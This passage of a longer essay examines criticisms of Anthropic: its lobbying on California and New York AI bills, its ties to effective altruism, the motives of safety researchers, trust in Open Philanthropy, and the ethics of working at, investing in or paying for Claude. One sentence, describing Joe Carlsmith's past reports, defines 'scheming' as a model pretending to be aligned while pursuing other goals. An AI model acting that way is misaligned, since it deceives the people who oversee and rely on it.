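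Dickens is right that Anthropic tried to weaken the bill and succeeded. But he lists this as evidence of lying, and it is poor evidence of that because Anthropic stated its demands and reasons in signed letters. Amodei's Senate testimony from July 2023 is better evidence of inconsistency. He urged the US Senate to require testing and audits during training and to set standards that models must pass before release. A year later, Anthropic opposed prescriptive standards. It cited his testimony in its letter for the warning about risk but did not mention the difference. It also described trouble applying its own policy, which would explain a change of view.

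### What Anthropic did about later bills

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's next attempt after SB 1047, and said it had carefully considered the lessons of the earlier bill. It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but said AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. Wiener's office described the bill as writing the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024.

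The endorsement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic opposes all regulation. It fits the company's 2024 preference for openness about safety plans over rules on their contents. It also fits Dickens's general view that companies will support only rules that place little burden on them.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark misdescribed New York's RAISE Act to the public. This is better evidence of misleading people than anything in the SB 1047 letters, though it is not one of Dickens's charges. Clark, who speaks for the company on policy, wrote in 2025 that the bill could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to developers training models with more than $100 million of computing power. Clark may have meant companies smaller than Google, but a company that can spend that much on one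 model is not small in the ordinary sense. A defender of the bill replied that courts keep the largest fines for severe violations, and that New York's financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the 72-hour reporting deadline, and covers only large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Ties to effective altruism

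The third charge probably refers to Levy's (2025) profile of the company, *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*, which Wired published on 28 March. Asked about effective altruism, Daniela Amodei said that she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who shapes Claude's character, said that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

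Two days later a pseudonymous EA Forum user, burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, called it dishonest to suggest that there were no strong ties. Besides Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky and Moskovitz's investment, burner2 pointed out that Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income that is closely tied to the movement. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. A commenter found a 2017 wedding page on which Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism".

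Karnofsky himself had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. Fortune (2025) found that the company had not announced the hire. Anthropic wasn't hiding it, though, since he had updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed the hire.

Defenders replied that people may decline a label, especially when a journalist might use it against them. Effective altruism's reputation had suffered badly since the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist added that many of the company's fiercest opponents belong to the movement too. The employee also thought the quotations were misleading when read alone, and would not have said them. Daniela Amodei has since described her relationship to the movement more warmly, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political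 ideology without belonging to the party.

Each of her statements is hard to call false on its own. Nobody else can say what she identifies with, and "outdated" is an opinion. "Not the expert" is the weakest of the three because she is married to Karnofsky, though it too can be literally true. But a Wired reader who knew nothing else would have got the wrong idea of how close the company is to the movement. As burner2 noted, she could have kept her distance from the label and still said that effective altruist principles motivate many people at Anthropic. Her answers can fairly be called evasive, but Dickens's "lying" is too strong. He added that this charge concerns only whether Anthropic can be trusted, not existential risk.

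## Should people who worry about AI risk work at Anthropic, fund it or pay for its products?

Dickens makes his charges of lying in a post that is mostly about other people. He writes that he finds it hard to trust that AI safety people really care about AI safety, and he gives Anthropic as one of several examples. If he is right, a worried researcher who joins Anthropic can't assume that their colleagues share the worry, and a donor who relies on Open Philanthropy's judgement can't assume that Open Philanthropy shares it.

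### Doubts about motives

The most obvious problem is that many people in AI safety have worked at AI companies or still do, so they stand to gain financially if AI advances faster. So do some of the people who give out grants. Dickens looked briefly at four grantmakers and found financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund (the site he has used for his own donations), but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. One person pointed out in reply that AI makes up so much of the stock market that a pause in AI development would cost most shareholders money.

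Enjoying their work can bias people too. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and like doing it, so Dickens is not surprised that they often decide machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. This research often makes models more capable too, and a pause would stop it. He wonders whether researchers who oppose a pause have ethical reasons or are protecting their careers.

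Some people have also told Dickens that they want AI soon because it might let them live forever. He thinks this makes selfish sense if the chance of catastrophe is moderate, say under 25 per cent, but he is appalled that anyone would gamble with all of humanity for it. Even the selfish case is weaker than he allows. As one reply argued, someone who isn't elderly or ill should still want a ten-year pause if it cuts the risk by a few percentage points. A 30-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 2 per cent chance of dying within ten years, so a pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 points improves their odds. A 70-year-old has about a 25 per cent chance of dying in that time, so the pause would have to lower the risk by far more to benefit them. AI companies employ many more 30-year-olds than 70-year-olds, so a wish to live longer should make most of their staff more cautious.

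When people challenged the post, Dickens admitted that he hadn't thought through what "really caring" meant, and divided people into the insincere, the rationalisers and the honestly mistaken. He added that he used to be too quick to assume pure motives in people he disagreed with. Someone asked where he would put a person who honestly weighs extinction against other things they value and sometimes accepts slightly more risk. Another participant placed this person closest to the rationalisers, which seems wrong because the person isn't deceiving themselves or anyone else. None of Dickens's three categories fits people who simply have different values well.

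Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, defended the motives of safety staff at AI companies. He knows many of them, at DeepMind and elsewhere, and said he would be "completely shocked" if half of them were not highly motivated by reducing existential risk. It is a fairly large part of his own motivation, though far from all of it. He said that they often joined because the arguments about AI risk convinced them, and that they complain when their team's work drifts away from that risk. He also argued that people who only want enjoyable machine learning work can find it in plenty of other places. Nanda thought most of the disputes were about facts and strategy, such as which risks are most likely and how soon AI will arrive. He thought it more reasonable to doubt senior leaders, who have messier incentives and can say less in public.

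Nanda sees how safety staff behave when nobody outside is watching, which Dickens doesn't, so his account is evidence against the idea that most of them are pretending. But he is describing colleagues, and people who rationalise look just as sincere as people who don't, so he can't rule out rationalising. Dickens lists incentives and harmful decisions, but as one participant noted, his examples would look the same whether a quarter of safety people behaved this way or all of them did. Dickens also guessed, without giving a basis for the figure, that for every organisation that is open about its motives, at least three only pretend to care about existential risk.

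Another commenter suggested that safety staff can be sincere, but that their employers settle each concern in a way that keeps the business going, and people who can't accept this leave or never join. That would fit both accounts, because Nanda could be right about almost everyone he knows and the companies would still race.

People may disagree about someone's motives even after he has stated them frankly. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, had published a list of his beliefs about AI. He put the chance that AI turns out bad for humans overall at 15 per cent, was not very worried about a violent takeover, and supported faster development so that people alive now, including his older relatives, could benefit. Dickens called this openness noble but thought the position very hard to justify, even if the chance of doom were one in a million. When someone pointed out that advanced AI might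 also reduce other extinction risks, Dickens conceded that he hadn't thought of that. Nanda believed Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce existential risk, but another participant, who had read the same statements, thought this was not among the main reasons for his work.

One reader proposed judging people by what they have given up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked millions of dollars to be free to speak, and protesters from the group Stop AI have gone to jail. Sacrifice is good evidence that someone means what they say. The reader accepted that it doesn't show these people are the most useful in AI safety.

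### Can donors trust Open Philanthropy?

In a 2024 quick take, Dickens called the funder Open Philanthropy "quite untrustworthy on AI safety", though he thought it was probably still good on other causes. A year earlier, he had considered it the gold standard for effective altruist analysis. He complained that it was reluctant to do anything to stop the AI companies or to fund people who were trying to. He also pointed to its connections with Anthropic, and agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

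The connections are real, and Open Philanthropy itself disclosed the most personal ones when it announced a grant to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, had stepped away from the organisation by the time Dickens wrote, which weakened the closest tie, but Moskovitz still had his investment in Anthropic. Dickens also suggested that Open Philanthropy's staff might profit from faster AI, but did not name anyone.

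Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that Open Philanthropy had serious problems, but thought they came mostly from its avoiding anyone who might embarrass it and refusing to support policy groups even slightly right of centre. He attributed the refusal to Moskovitz being a major Democratic donor, and said he didn't think conflicts of interest explained it. Habryka called his comments speculative. He also has a stake in the matter, since by his account his own organisation could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money.

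A second critic had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk to policymakers. The critic thought it would probably defend this by saying the messengers were too inexperienced. The critic also thought Open Philanthropy had steered so many people into testing models and into policies like Anthropic's RSP largely because it was biased towards trusting the AI companies. But the critic credited it with building the field, funding people before AI safety was popular, and starting the careers of some leading policy specialists, especially in Britain.

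None of this shows that a tie to Anthropic changed a particular grant. A better test would compare how Open Philanthropy treats critics of Anthropic with how it treats critics of OpenAI. Habryka, who made a rough version of this comparison, thought grantees could safely criticise OpenAI because Open Philanthropy's relations with it had already broken down. He thought they could also mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but that telling the company it was harmful or should stop was still slightly risky. Dickens's theory predicts this pattern, but so far the pattern is only one person's impression.

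Open Philanthropy tried to explain some of its reasoning to people who distrusted it. Carlsmith helped lead its research on how soon powerful AI might arrive, how fast it might develop and how dangerous it might be. An early goal was to let thoughtful readers who didn't trust the staff follow their views, and either be persuaded or show them where they had gone wrong. This helps people who doubt the funder's beliefs about AI, but it does less to address Dickens's complaint, which is about the grants the funder makes and refuses.

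Donors who stop trusting Open Philanthropy have few alternatives of similar size. One participant guessed that the other big AI safety funders together had less than a tenth of its money, and thought this made taking a well-paid job and making large donations more attractive. Another put spending on AI safety at around $400 million a year and said the other main employers and funders were the AI companies. A researcher who turns down Open Philanthropy's money because of its ties to Anthropic may therefore end up working for an AI company, with a more direct conflict of interest.

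### Taking a job at Anthropic

Dickens has not said outright whether people should work at Anthropic. His arguments count against taking a capabilities job there, since he doesn't think the company should push the frontier. Some people who defend working at AI companies agree with him about such jobs. The EA Forum post *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* asks readers to judge people mostly by their role rather than their employer. In the discussion, its author called it morally wrong for engineers with plenty of other options to choose capabilities research. But the author also thought that some work that could make AI safer, such as promoting self-regulation in the industry, can only be done inside AI companies.

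The author would still prefer capabilities teams to be full of people who worry about safety. Dickens can answer that people with that worry founded Anthropic and still run it, and he thinks they have made the danger worse.

His arguments are less decisive about safety jobs. He sees some value in alignment research, but he doubts that it needs frontier models and expects the companies' current plans to fail. On his view, a job aimed at changing what the company does makes more sense than another research job. Even so, he generally prefers working against the companies to working with them.

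A defender of the companies wrote on LessWrong that many of the older generation of safety researchers, including the defender, no longer need grants because they work at AI companies or in government. The defender took the amount of safety work at the companies as a sign that independent funding mattered less. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because research can be concentrated in the wrong place and funders can help move it. For job seekers, the reply also implies that a shortage of good jobs outside the companies is partly a result of earlier researchers' choices.

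A safety job also looks more useful to someone who expects alignment to be easier. The Anthropic employee who saw only a 5 per cent chance that the world would need a pause of 10 to 30 years has a coherent reason to stay, because on that view the company's safety research could well succeed in time. To justify taking the job, someone who shares Dickens's estimate of a 2 in 3 chance of catastrophe under current plans would need to believe they could change those plans.

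Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 is a useful case because he had already considered the dangers. At Open Philanthropy he wrote long reports on AI systems that seek power and on "scheming", in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. His new work is on Claude's character and principles, which only Anthropic can decide, so an outsider could criticise the work but not do it. Dickens's objection that safety researchers could work just as well elsewhere therefore doesn't apply to this job, but his objection that a better Claude also helps Anthropic to compete still does. Carlsmith showed his announcement to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it, but said that he was speaking only for himself.

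*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, posted on the EA Forum in April 2025, is an April Fools' joke that urges staff to quit and start a safer company, with a nonprofit board that can dismiss the chief executive and a big technology firm that supplies the computing power. OpenAI already had this structure, and Anthropic itself began when worried staff left OpenAI. The joke also predicts that governments will surely act once researchers resign in public and put the chance of doom above 10 per cent, both of which researchers had already done.

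Dickens would accept the satire's point. He says DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist) were all started in the name of safety and have greatly increased the danger. By his reasoning, leaving Anthropic helps only if the people who leave don't start another such company.

### Shares and investment

Owning shares makes it harder for staff to judge these questions fairly. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. After a listing, and usually a wait of some months, they can sell whenever insider trading rules allow.

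A stock market listing weakens the conflict of interest for staff who sell their shares. They no longer lose money if Anthropic slows down, and they can afford to resign. The conflict grows for staff who keep their shares, because they can see in the daily share price how much money they lose when a model is delayed or a colleague issues a public warning. A listing could also turn many employees into large donors. If they give to AI safety while still holding shares, they will have the same conflict of interest that Dickens complained of at Open Philanthropy.

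Outside investors have a simpler choice. Buying newly issued shares gives Anthropic money to spend, while buying from another shareholder can help it only indirectly, by pushing up the share price so that the company can raise more later. Dickens's objections apply most clearly to buying new shares, but a popular company can often find another buyer, so one person's refusal may make little difference.

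### Paying for Claude

Far more people pay for AI than invest in it. In the discussion under Dickens's 2025 post, one participant found it weird that safety advocates accuse AI companies of endangering humanity while paying for and reviewing their products. The participant compared this to condemning an arms maker for its cluster bombs and then happily unboxing its latest rocket launcher.

One respondent agreed that AI can make safety researchers more productive, but called not giving money to people who do bad things "a strong heuristic". Although a self-described believer in utilitarianism, the respondent had too often seen people justify harmful acts by their expected benefits and turn out to be wrong. They promised to buy no more AI subscriptions. The same reasoning counts against Anthropic's founding argument, which also depends on accepting a harm now for the sake of a larger benefit.

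Dickens took a softer line in an essay of 4 October 2025, *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* He disclosed that he paid for Claude and tried to work out how much someone would have to donate to AI safety to cancel the harm. His model follows a subscriber's dollar through several steps:

| Step | Dickens's estimate |
|---|---|
| Added company value per dollar of revenue | About $7 |
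| Share of its value that a company raises as new money | 5 to 20 per cent |
| Spending by frontier AI companies in 2026 | $66 billion |
| Current yearly spending on AI safety | $30 million to $100 million |
| Spending needed to cancel the companies' harm | 10 to 100 times as much |

The top two rows imply that a dollar of subscriptions leads to between 35 cents and $1.40 of extra spending by AI companies. By this estimate, paying for Claude does about as much harm per dollar as investing in Anthropic. The other rows convert the extra spending into a donation. The model's average result is 87 cents for every dollar spent, or about $17 a month for a $20 subscription.

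The average of 87 cents depends on extreme cases, because the median answer is only 6 cents. Dickens also mentions that investors had valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue. Using that ratio and the top of every other range gives about $1.09. With a median of 6 cents, the average can't reach 87 cents unless some results are well above $1.09. The spending figure also seems to contain a slip. He assumed that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had raised about $63 billion, that the money would last 18 months, and that these companies made up half of the industry's spending. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, which would lower the answer by about a fifth. Using the LessWrong commenter's figure of $400 million a year for AI safety would raise the answer at least fourfold.

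Dickens admitted that he had no clue how much it would cost to offset the harm, and that money alone can't make AI safe. He also said that paying Anthropic might do good, because it may be the least unsafe AI company. He expected speeding up Anthropic to be bad but was not confident, a milder view than his LessWrong comments suggest.

By Dickens's figures, a subscription is easy to justify for anyone who does useful safety work. If Claude saves a researcher one hour a month, that hour is probably worth more than the $17 donation. Dickens decided to give an extra dollar to AI safety for every dollar he spent on Claude, or $240 a year, and he was still using Claude to review his drafts in 2026. He raised the objection in his essay that a strict rule against doing harm would forbid the subscription however much he donated, but he did not resolve it.
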